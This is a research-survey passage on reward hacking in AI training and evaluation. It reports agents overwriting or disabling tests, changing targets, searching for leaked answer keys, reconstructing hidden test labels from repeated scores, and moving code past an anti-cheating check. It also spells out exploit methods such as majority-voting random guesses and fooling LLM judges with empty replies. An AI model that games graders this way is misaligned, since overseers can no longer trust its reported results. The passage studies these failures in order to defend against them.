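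In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, producing 307,420 verdicts. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. In the default configuration of one popular library, 93 percent of the rejections came from spaces and punctuation, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one.

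The same audit found a false positive. One checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in 10,000, so it rejects 9,000 when the answer is 8,999 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. When the answer is a million, it accepts anything within 100. This is a real flaw, but it is of little use for gaming the checker because a model's answer must already be very close to the right one.

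Research on training with faulty checkers seems to contradict itself. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts, one in which training tolerates false positives and one in which it amplifies them. *Checking the Checkers* reconciles most of the results by asking whether the model can trigger the error. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, a difference of

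$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

While $J$ is positive, right answers still pay better, and random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, against 76 percent with clean rewards. (Llama-3.1-8B was less hardy and collapsed at 30 percent.)

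When something the model can write triggers a checker's error, the model can trigger that error on purpose. The "python" flaw, which nearly eliminated correct answers, comes from the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). In the same experiments, a checker that wrongly accepted answers opening with "Certainly" did less damage, but still held accuracy at 64.3 percent, about 21 points lower than with a sound checker. False negatives can also teach unwanted habits. When a checker rejected English answers, the model learned to answer in Chinese, though this didn't harm the mathematics.

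### Judges that accept a colon

Language models can match "3 hours" to "180 minutes", so developers sometimes use one to compare an answer with the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a flaw in this method when a training run collapsed. The model's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, with phrases like "Solution" or "Thought process:" and no answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer.

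The researchers then tried ten empty or generic replies, including a single space and a colon, on a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66 percent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51 percent and GPT-4o 10 percent. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1 percent. The older models did worst, but people often choose small, cheap judges for training because the judge has to read every solution.

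A more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. Huang and colleagues had a small language model re-examine the answers that the rules rejected, which raised average test accuracy by 2.3 points over rules alone. They then fine-tuned this judge to recognise more correct answers. It did so on a fixed set of examples, but the model being trained learned to fool it, and the judge's rewards drifted away from GPT-4o's reference rewards.

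Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by training it on 20,000 extra examples of contentless opening sentences labelled as wrong, and its acceptance of the ten replies fell to nearly zero. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a similar repair in another study prevented every collapse that the old judge had caused. But a fresh search found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Judging open-ended prose is even harder because there is no reference answer to compare with.

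### An exact answer in a file that the model can edit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that answer-matching in mathematics leaves practically no loophole. That is about right if only the answer matters, but too generous if the reasoning matters too. To study cheating, they took an arithmetic game with an exact check and gave the model more freedom to act.

In the game, the player combines some numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. With 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 37, a solution is $4 \times 7 + 9$. The model can edit both files it receives, one with the numbers and the target and the other with the test. It can change the target to 20 and submit $4+7+9$, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends on the edited files. The researchers separately check the solution against the original problem, so they know exactly when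 the model has cheated.

Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini before training them with reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2 percent of those (fewer than 200) were cheats. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the six were cheating on a large scale. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96 percent of its final episodes. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all. Every model had access to the same loopholes, so the differences lie in the models' propensity or ability to cheat.

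The preparation also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples always changed the target. Cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the share of cheats among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3 to 38 percent. Most of these cheats had the expected outputs written into the program.

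When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the example solutions, the same model almost never cheated and solved about 78 percent of the problems. A follow-up, *Right in the Right Way* (2026), left cheats in 10 percent of its examples but added a reward for resembling the examples overall, which also kept cheating low. The most direct fix is to keep the test and the original numbers where the model can't edit them. This removes both exploits and leaves the arithmetic as easy to check as before.

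### Looking for the answer key on the open web

BrowseComp shows why write-protection isn't always enough. The test has 1,266 questions with short answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes runs in which the model could search the web, open pages and run code, using up to 10 million tokens. The set-up didn't let the model edit the questions or the reference answers, but copies of the answers existed elsewhere.

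The model was looking for such copies in the eighteen attempts mentioned earlier, two of which succeeded. According to Anthropic's March 2026 account, which Rogero summarises, the model worked out which test a question came from, then tried to find and decode the stored answers online. If the runs covered every question at least once, the model made such an attempt in at most 1.4 percent of episodes and succeeded in at most 0.16 percent.

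The changelog of Anthropic's system card counts "unintended solutions" more broadly, without separating deliberate searches for the answer key from other leaks. An improved detection system found three more in the best run with a single agent. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In a version where one agent delegates to several others, the system found eleven. When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, the agents still got eight of the eleven right. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports five of eleven. An agent can therefore use a leak on a question it could have answered without one, so a count of exploits overstates how much they raise the score.

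Comparing the answers more carefully could not have caught these cases, because the answers were right. Anthropic had to look at how the agents got them. Blocking a source works only for the copies that somebody has found, and Rogero describes agents that used copies on third-party sites when they couldn't use the original.

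## Why would more steps and more freedom create more ways to pass?

The agents that searched for BrowseComp's answer key had the open web and a very large token budget. They could not have tried this offline, and they would hardly have got far in five steps. Longer and freer tasks can give an agent more ways to exploit its grader, but they don't always. The usual arguments that they do concern untested combinations of features, repeated chances to find a flaw, the effort of cheating compared with doing the task, and the lack of detail in a single final score. All of these arguments depend on the grader being incomplete, and some also depend on substantial further conditions.

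### What extra freedom does to an imperfect reward

Part of the claim follows from how Skalse and colleagues define hackability. They call a stand-in for the true reward hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A new tool adds to the agent's possible policies and removes none, so it can create such a pair but can't remove one.

Making the task bigger has a similar effect. In the cleaning-robot example, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe because the ignored kitchen is worth no more than either of them. If the house also has a garage, worth 1 and unrewarded, then cleaning the kitchen and the garage earns 0 for work worth 2, while cleaning the attic earns 1 for work worth 1. The same reward is now hackable because the house grew. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details as long as together they matter less than any single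 thing the reward includes. If each tested feature of a program is worth 1 and each untested detail 0.05, the details outweigh a feature once there are more than 20 of them.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies, some useful unhackable stand-in exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the theorem, but it rules out only a degenerate case. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a developer's own grader is unhackable.

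Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a very low dishwashing score but do enormous good. That makes the dishwashing reward hackable, but no training run will find a policy that solves climate change. Most of the trajectories that freedom adds consist of pointless commands and half-finished edits that neither do the work nor pass the grader.

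*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the behavior a set of policies contains from the behavior an optimizer can find on a limited budget. A larger set has at least as much capacity for error as any smaller set inside it. But an agent that can move far from its starting behavior isn't necessarily more vulnerable than one that can't, because an exploit may be close to where it starts.

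A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, ignores the useless trajectories. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a stand-in $\tilde r$ that correlates with the true reward $r$ is hackable only if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which means that the policy with the best stand-in score does worse, by the true reward, than some reference policy. Under this definition a thousand new ways to fail change nothing, while a single new exploit can change the verdict if it beats every honest score.

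Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of giving agents more freedom. They trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated environments. In a traffic simulation, where the agent sets the acceleration of certain cars, the researchers varied its freedom by rounding its choices to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the faulty reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

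They also found sudden shifts to exploitation as neural networks got larger, not as actions got finer. In one task, cars had to merge onto a highway, and the stand-in rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped their car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain network size. The same loophole was available to the small networks, so the jumps reflect an agent's ability to find exploits rather than the number of exploits that exist. The evidence on freedom of action itself comes from only one traffic simulation.

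### Untested combinations

Suppose a program has $n$ features and its developer writes one test for each. Features that work separately can still fail together. For example, export and password protection may each work, but the exported file has no password. The $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 features have 45 pairs and 100 features have 4,950. If the developer adds tests only as fast as features, the tested share of the pairs shrinks.

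Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a theorem about agents with tools. They assume that each of $T$ tools adds at least one dimension of quality (does the agent use the tool correctly?), and that some fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs adds another (does it pass the output of one tool to the other properly?). The number of dimensions is then

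$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share of dimensions that the grader covers falls toward zero. Here is what that looks like with $\alpha = 0.1$ and two checks per tool:

| Tools | Dimensions of quality, at least | Checks | Share covered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 15 | 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 595 | 200 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 2,000 | 4% |

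One test can exercise many combinations at once, which undermines the assumption that every dimension needs its own check. For three features that are each on or off, four tests (all off, and the three ways to have exactly two on) cover all four combinations of every pair. Ten well-chosen tests do the same for 100 features. Software testers call such a set of tests a covering array. NIST (2016), the US standards agency, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and that no known failure has involved more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a typical two-parameter fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2.

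So the number of tests need not grow rapidly, at least for accidental bugs. But someone still has to know the right result of each test, and training may push an agent toward exactly the failures the tests miss. If the agent can see the ten tests, it can also pass them by storing the ten expected outputs.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, attributes the growth of reward hacking on larger programs to their "compositional surface area", or the ways their parts combine. If two parts fail to work together and no test checks them as a pair, that pair adds to the exploitable surface even if the agent broke it by honest mistake. The surface can therefore grow even if agents are no more inclined to cheat.

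None of this applies to a complete checker such as Lean's kernel, however many pairs of steps a proof contains. Wang and Huang themselves make an exception for formal verification. That exception fits poorly with their claim that a judge who gives a single overall score covers only one dimension, however much it examines, because Lean's kernel also gives a single verdict. Coverage depends on how much of the work can change the verdict, not on how many numbers the verdict contains.

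### Effort moves to what the grader measures

Gaps in a grader do more harm when agents work harder on some things than others, as economists have long known employees do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, so that higher pay for one draws attention away from the others. Factory workers on piece rates may make more goods of worse quality, or neglect their machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested basics and give up on curiosity and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her geography students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

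Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the job well. The harder the rest of the job is to measure, the weaker the incentives on the measured part should be.

Wang and Huang adapt this model to AI agents. Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality dimension $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the score, and $\lambda$ how much the score, rather than the true goal, drives the agent. The agent then acts as if a measured dimension were worth $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, so it puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones.

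Their further claim that hacking grows without bound as tools multiply and coverage falls doesn't follow. If the score covers nothing, the agent shrinks every value by the same factor $1-\lambda$, so the proportions stay right and it divides its effort exactly as the task's author would want, as in the fixed-wage case. In this model the distortion is worst at some intermediate coverage, so a drop in coverage can reduce or increase it.

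A fixed wage doesn't work in reinforcement learning, because if every attempt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance in the main job is hard to measure. This result applies better to AI agents, and would mean withholding web access or write permission when the grader is weak. But open-ended tasks tend to have the weakest graders, and agents often can't do them without that access.

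### More steps, more chances

Suppose that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of giving the agent a usable exploit, such as a test file it can edit. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one exploit in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is about 1 percent for 10 steps and 63 percent for 1,000. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the same arithmetic for ordinary failure. If each step has the same chance of ending the attempt, the success rate decays exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

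This result depends mostly on the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that nine tasks in ten contain no exploit, and that in the tenth the agent has a 1 percent chance of finding one at each step. The average chance per step is still 0.1 percent, but a longer run mostly gives the agent more time to find the same flaw, or to search where there is none. In the extreme case, the agent notices a flaw either at once or never, so the length of the run doesn't affect its chance of finding one.

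| Steps | Independent steps | One task in ten has a flaw | The agent sees it at once or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |

(Correlation can also go the other way. An agent that searches 1,000 places without repeating itself, one of which holds an exploit, is certain to come upon it.)

Real tasks probably resemble the middle column more than the first, since the successful attacks of Zeng and colleagues clustered on certain tasks.

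Research on ordinary failure has the same problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate, because the risk of failure seems to decline as a task goes on. The paper argues that data from different tasks can't show this. Hard tasks stop agents early, so the runs that last are mostly on easy tasks, and the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk within it declines. To learn whether longer tasks give agents more chances to cheat, researchers would also need to run the same task repeatedly, and record the step at which the agent first found the flaw.

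A theorem about a neighboring problem shows how length and error can interact. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, not agents with a faulty grader. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in predicting a single step, from 0 for perfect to 1 for entirely wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the ranking mistakes that a designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The model can't cause a larger mistake as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

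$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an error of 0.001 allows a horizon of about 11 steps, and an error of 0.00001 allows about 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the horizon only about tenfold. With no error, the safe horizon is unlimited. Similarly, a complete proof checker leaves no chance of an exploit at any step, so there is still none after a thousand steps.

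### When cheating is the easier way

A larger task takes more work to do honestly, but it may not take more work to cheat on. Suppose each feature of a program takes 2,000 tokens to write, while finding and disabling the test script takes 50,000 tokens whatever the program's size. Honest work then takes fewer tokens than cheating if the program has fewer than 25 features, but four times as many if it has 100.

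Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, base a method for detecting reward hacking on the premise that models hack when the loophole is easier than the task. In one of their set-ups, the correct answer appears in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number, and copying it is less work than solving the problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that attempted exploits on very long software tasks cost 0.05 to 0.45 times as much as honest runs, though none earned a reward.

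However, an exploit that takes little effort has an advantage only if something discourages effort. The usual reward is 1 for a pass, whether the run took five thousand tokens or five million. Effort then matters mainly because of limits on run length, penalties for long answers, or the model's habits from earlier training.

Length probably does more harm by making honest success rarer. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that are each right 99 percent of the time. The chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. Compare this with an exploit that always takes 10 such steps and then fools the grader half the time, for a success rate of 45 percent. On a 10-step task, honest work succeeds 90 percent of the time and is clearly the better bet. Beyond about 80 steps, the exploit passes more often. An agent that tried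 both equally would then have more cheats than honest runs among its successes, and training would reinforce them accordingly. (Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, which pushes the crossover further out.)

The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues fit this account, since GPT-5 nano cheated mainly on the ones it could rarely solve. But the harder puzzles were still not long projects, so they support the part about honest success, not an effect of length itself.

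Exploits can get longer too. Some of the attempts in *SWE-Marathon* took more than 30 or 40 steps, and every extra step can fail or give the agent away. Suppose each step of an exploit works 98 percent of the time and escapes notice 98 percent of the time. A 5-step exploit then succeeds unnoticed about 82 percent of the time, and a 40-step exploit about 20 percent. So the assumption that an exploit takes a fixed amount of effort suits a grader with one weak spot, such as an editable test script, better than a grader with several independent stages. Detection also depends on someone reading the evidence, and five suspicious steps are much easier to miss in a run of 1,000 than in a run of 20.

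### One score for a whole run

An agent might write nine features properly, then overwrite the test for the tenth and pass. If the run gets a single reward, the standard algorithm gives every step the same positive advantage, including the overwriting. Current systems for long tasks still work much like this. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long command-line tasks, counts the tests the work passes but delivers the count as one number at the end of each stretch of the run. The paper reports a side effect in a smaller model, whose runs grew uncontrollably longer because prolonging them was a way to pass more tests.

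Over many runs, an algorithm can work out which steps tend to precede success, but this gets harder with length. In Emadi's model, each later step preserves only a fraction $\eta$ of the difference that an earlier step made to the outcome. With $n$ runs and an initial signal of strength $\Delta^2$, final outcomes are informative only about steps within roughly

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

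steps of the end. For 10,000 runs, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, that is 47 steps, and ten times as many runs would add only 14. Trying the same task many times in parallel helps less than one might hope. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones.

This makes both honest work and cheating hard to learn, but it probably still favors some exploits. Overwriting a test settles the score regardless of what the agent does next, so the connection between that step and the reward barely weakens. The benefit of a sensible design decision at step 5 can easily get lost in later steps.

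Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more optimistic about final scores. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$, provided the data cover the relevant states and actions well. But their error bound scales as $H^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$, so keeping it fixed while going from 10 steps to 1,000 takes a million times as much data. Emadi replies that his processes fall outside their theorem because coverage gets exponentially worse with length.

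This dispute is only partly relevant to reward hacking, because Jia and colleagues assume that the total is the true reward. If it isn't, an algorithm that perfectly identified which steps earned the score would correctly include overwriting the test, and would therefore learn the cheat faster.

A pass looks the same whether the agent solved the task or fooled the grader, in one-line answers and long projects alike. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze training against a fixed pass/fail grader that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass and $q$ the share of those passes that are hacks. Training pushes $p$ up regardless of what happens to $q$. If $p$ rises from 50 to 60 percent while $q$ rises from 20 to 50 percent, the reward improves, but correct answers drop from 40 to 30 percent of the total. Hacks can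 also reinforce themselves, because their effect on the model's parameters is proportional to their share of the passes.

Moya and colleagues then prove that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. If every accepted answer were correct in one world and some were wrong in another, the same grader would give the same scores in both, so the model would learn the same things and the records would match down to the last parameter. More runs with the same grader don't help. Detection requires outside knowledge of what a correct answer looks like, so they test a remedy of auditing some of the accepted answers and correcting the training accordingly. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced hacks and increased correct answers. Their theorem doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the effort an audit takes does. An auditor with an answer key can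 judge a sum in seconds, whereas an auditor of a program with 100 features has those 4,950 pairs to consider.

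## What can an agent learn by submitting again and again?

An agent that can submit work, see the score and submit again may not need a flaw in its grader. It learns a little about the held-out test's answers from each score, and over a long episode it can learn enough to pass without doing the intended work, even though nobody has leaked a file. The relevant measure of length here is the number of scored submissions, because an agent that works for a week and submits once gets its only score too late to use it.

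Many graders judge from a sample, such as 1,000 labelled examples or a few simulated games, and an agent that submits repeatedly can fit its work to the sample instead of the task. A sound proof checker doesn't have this weakness, however often the agent submits.

### What 400 random guesses reveal

Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and the grader reports the share that a submission gets right. An agent can ignore the questions and do this:

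1. Fill in all 1,000 answers at random, submit them and note the score. Do this 400 times.
2. Wherever a guess scored below half, flip all its answers, so that 48 percent becomes 52.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the 400 guesses.

The combined answers get about 69 percent of the labels right. On 1,000 new questions, the agent would again get 50 percent right, because it has learned nothing about the subject.

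*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a close variant that discards the low-scoring guesses instead of flipping them. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated machine-learning competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score was far too good, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The 69 percent follows from a short calculation. With $n$ labels, a random guess scores half on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 points for 1,000 labels. Flipping turns every deviation into a gain, and the average gain is $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, or 1.26 points. So each guess now has a 51.26 percent chance of being right about any given label. Among 400 votes on that label, about 205 are right on average, five more than half, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{400}/2 = 10$ votes. The right answer is therefore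 ahead by half a standard deviation, and it wins about 69 percent of the time. For $k$ guesses,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the last step holds while the gain is small. The square root appears because the lead grows in proportion to $k$ but the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$.

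| Random guesses | Accuracy on the 1,000 hidden labels | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 50% |

If the grader reports exact scores, the agent can use an even simpler method and change one answer at a time. A rise of 0.1 points means the new answer is right. After 400 changes, the agent knows 400 labels and can guess the other 600, scoring about 70 percent. Voting does nearly as well with much less information, since the agent needs to know only whether each submission scored above half. Rounding the scores is therefore a weak defense on its own.

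### How much can leak

Counting the feedback an agent could have seen gives a general limit on how misleading its final score can be. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that if all the feedback fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories. Each history leads to one final submission, which could have been written down before anyone drew the test data. A misleading score is very unlikely for any one of these submissions, but the test has to be reliable for all $2^k$ at once, so the possible error grows with $\sqrt{k}$.

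Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives the bound in a convenient form. For scores between 0 and 1, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. For 400 bits, 1,000 labels and 95 percent confidence, $r$ is 37 points. The voting method gains 19, so no cleverer use of the same 400 bits could do much more than twice as well.

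An honest analyst can also overfit held-out data, even when using it as a precaution. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, each example had 10,000 attributes, all of them pure noise. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training data and the 10,000 held-out examples, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. Each attribute was in effect a random guess at the label, and the analyst used the held-out data to choose which guesses to keep. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the held-out examples, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50 percent on new data.

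### The best of many noisy scores

An agent can also gain by simply submitting many versions and keeping the best. Say that 16 programs would each solve 70 percent of all possible problems, and a test contains 100 of them. The scores scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of the 16 will score about 78 on average. In general, the best of $K$ equally good candidates scores

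$$\mu + \sigma\kappa_K,$$

where $\mu$ is their true level, $\sigma$ the noise in one score and $\kappa_K$ the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16, and grows very slowly after that. The best of 400 random guesses at the yes-or-no labels would score only about 55 percent, against 69 for the vote. So picking a winner is a much weaker exploit than combining the guesses, but it happens to people and agents who have no intention of cheating.

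Hu and Tang (2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*) measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The set stayed the same in every round. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

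An agent that understands this can deliberately make its work erratic. Suppose the grader keeps the best of 311 runs and the scores follow a bell curve. A steady program that averages 500 with a standard deviation of 20 will have a best score of about 560. A program that averages 450 with a standard deviation of 200 will have a best score of about 1,030.

### Three cases from EdgeBench

This happened while ByteDance's Seed team was developing *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 134 tasks in which agents work for at least 12 hours. The agent works in one container and submits to a judge in another, so it can't read or edit the hidden tests, but it does get feedback.

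In a task based on the game NetHack, an agent worked out that more variable play gave it a better chance of one very high score, so it removed a fixed random seed from its program. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and determines its output. Over 311 submissions, the agent's best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484.

Another agent was supposed to predict how a fluid flows behind a cylinder. The judge reported the size of the error for each case, and the agent treated these errors as equations. If a guess of 0 is off by 3, the answer is 3 or −3, and a second guess shows which. When an error covers several numbers, it takes more guesses to work out each one. After more than 400 submissions, the agent had rebuilt the hidden targets, and a lookup table of them scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165.

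The third task was to control a simulated walking robot, and the judge used a single episode with one fixed seed. One run produced a controller that earned 301.5 on that seed but averaged only about 12 over 100 other episodes.

All three cases come from the construction and stress-testing of the tasks, before the team repaired or dropped them. They show that such exploits exist and that agents found them, but they give no rate. (The team also found an exploit that didn't depend on feedback. An agent moved forbidden code into a folder that the anti-cheating check skipped, and scored 0.980 where the best legitimate attempt got 0.121.)

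### Agents that search without trying to cheat

Ordinary searches often extract far less information from repeated submissions than is mathematically possible. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and found no sign that the public scores were inflated. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied over a hundred Kaggle contests and found little serious overfitting.

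AI agents can also submit many times without overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred scored attempts. Their scores on the reused data stayed close to their scores on untouched data throughout. Yet with 5,000 yes-or-no labels, the size of the smaller test sets, 300 submissions would be enough to gain about 8 points by voting. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the test examples and told them to maximize the score "at all costs", the measured result was over 10 percent better than the true one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

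*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an intermediate case where agents had a tool that scored their work against the test labels. In 4.4 percent of 4,800 runs, the pattern of calls to the tool suggested that the agent was adjusting its answers to the score, with up to 111 calls in a single run. Leaving those runs out hardly changed the average result.

Overfitting is more common when a program can recognize the test. In Gallego's experiments, three leading models spent 10 to 15 rounds making graphics-chip programs faster, with no instruction to cheat. Of 53 programs that got faster on the measured settings, 16 failed to improve on a hidden setting or gave wrong results there. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, noticed that one parameter always equalled 2 in the measured settings and wrote a special fast route for that value. The program ran about eight times as fast when the parameter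 was 2, but 10 percent slower than the original when it was 3. Not all 16 cases are gaming, since in two of them the hardware couldn't run any faster. Still, a dozen rounds were enough for overfitting because the agent could see what distinguished the tested settings and didn't have to infer it from scores.

These were mostly short programs and prediction problems. SpecBench examines whether longer search has the same effect on large software projects.

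### Coarser feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This makes the voting method less effective because each record makes the next one harder to set. Among 400 random guesses, only six or seven would set a record even without a margin. With the Ladder, the worst-case error over $k$ submissions grows with a power of $\log k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$.

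The margin is essential because without it, an agent could change one answer at a time and learn from "new record" or "no record" whether each change was right. With a margin of 3 points on 1,000 labels, the agent needs a net gain of more than 30 correct answers to set a new record. Capping the number of records also limits what the agent can learn. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and seven records, which leaves about 14 million possible sequences of replies instead of more than 500 trillion.

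Safeguards against false progress don't always hinder honest work. In the same study, agents that learned only whether they had improved did as well on untouched data as agents that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule, which requires more evidence to accept a change as the number of possible histories grows. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds each, keeping the best-scoring change led to accepting 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly a fifth of all those accepted. The strict rule led to none, and the final classifiers were about equally good on fresh data (7.02 points better than at the start, against 7.04), so the false acceptances did little lasting harm here. A cruder correction also avoided them, but it rejected so many real improvements that the gain was only 2.35 points.

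However, the agents in both studies had plenty of other data to learn from. Coarse feedback probably hurts more when the judge is the main source of information. *EdgeBench* describes an agent that had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves. The judge scored five components separately, so the agent could see that its model of the source was the weakest part, which it could not have learned from a bare "no improvement". It raised that component's score from 64.2 to 89.0 in one hour and 17 submissions.

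But detailed feedback also helps an agent search for whatever answer passes. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, warns that any signal of failure allows this, and suggests feedback that identifies the faulty step without revealing what a passing answer looks like. It also proposes comparing agents that get feedback with agents that retry without it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly compares agents that learn whether each answer is correct with agents that learn only that the system has saved it.

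### Fewer submissions and fresh tests

A limit on submissions is easy to enforce, but the gain from guessing shrinks only with the square root of the number of guesses. Cutting 400 guesses to 25 removes 94 percent of the submissions and still leaves a gain of 5 points out of 19. Honest agents may lose more from such a limit. Only 27 of the gravitational-wave agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but together those 27 raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. Its first 11 submissions had brought only 4.5 of those points.

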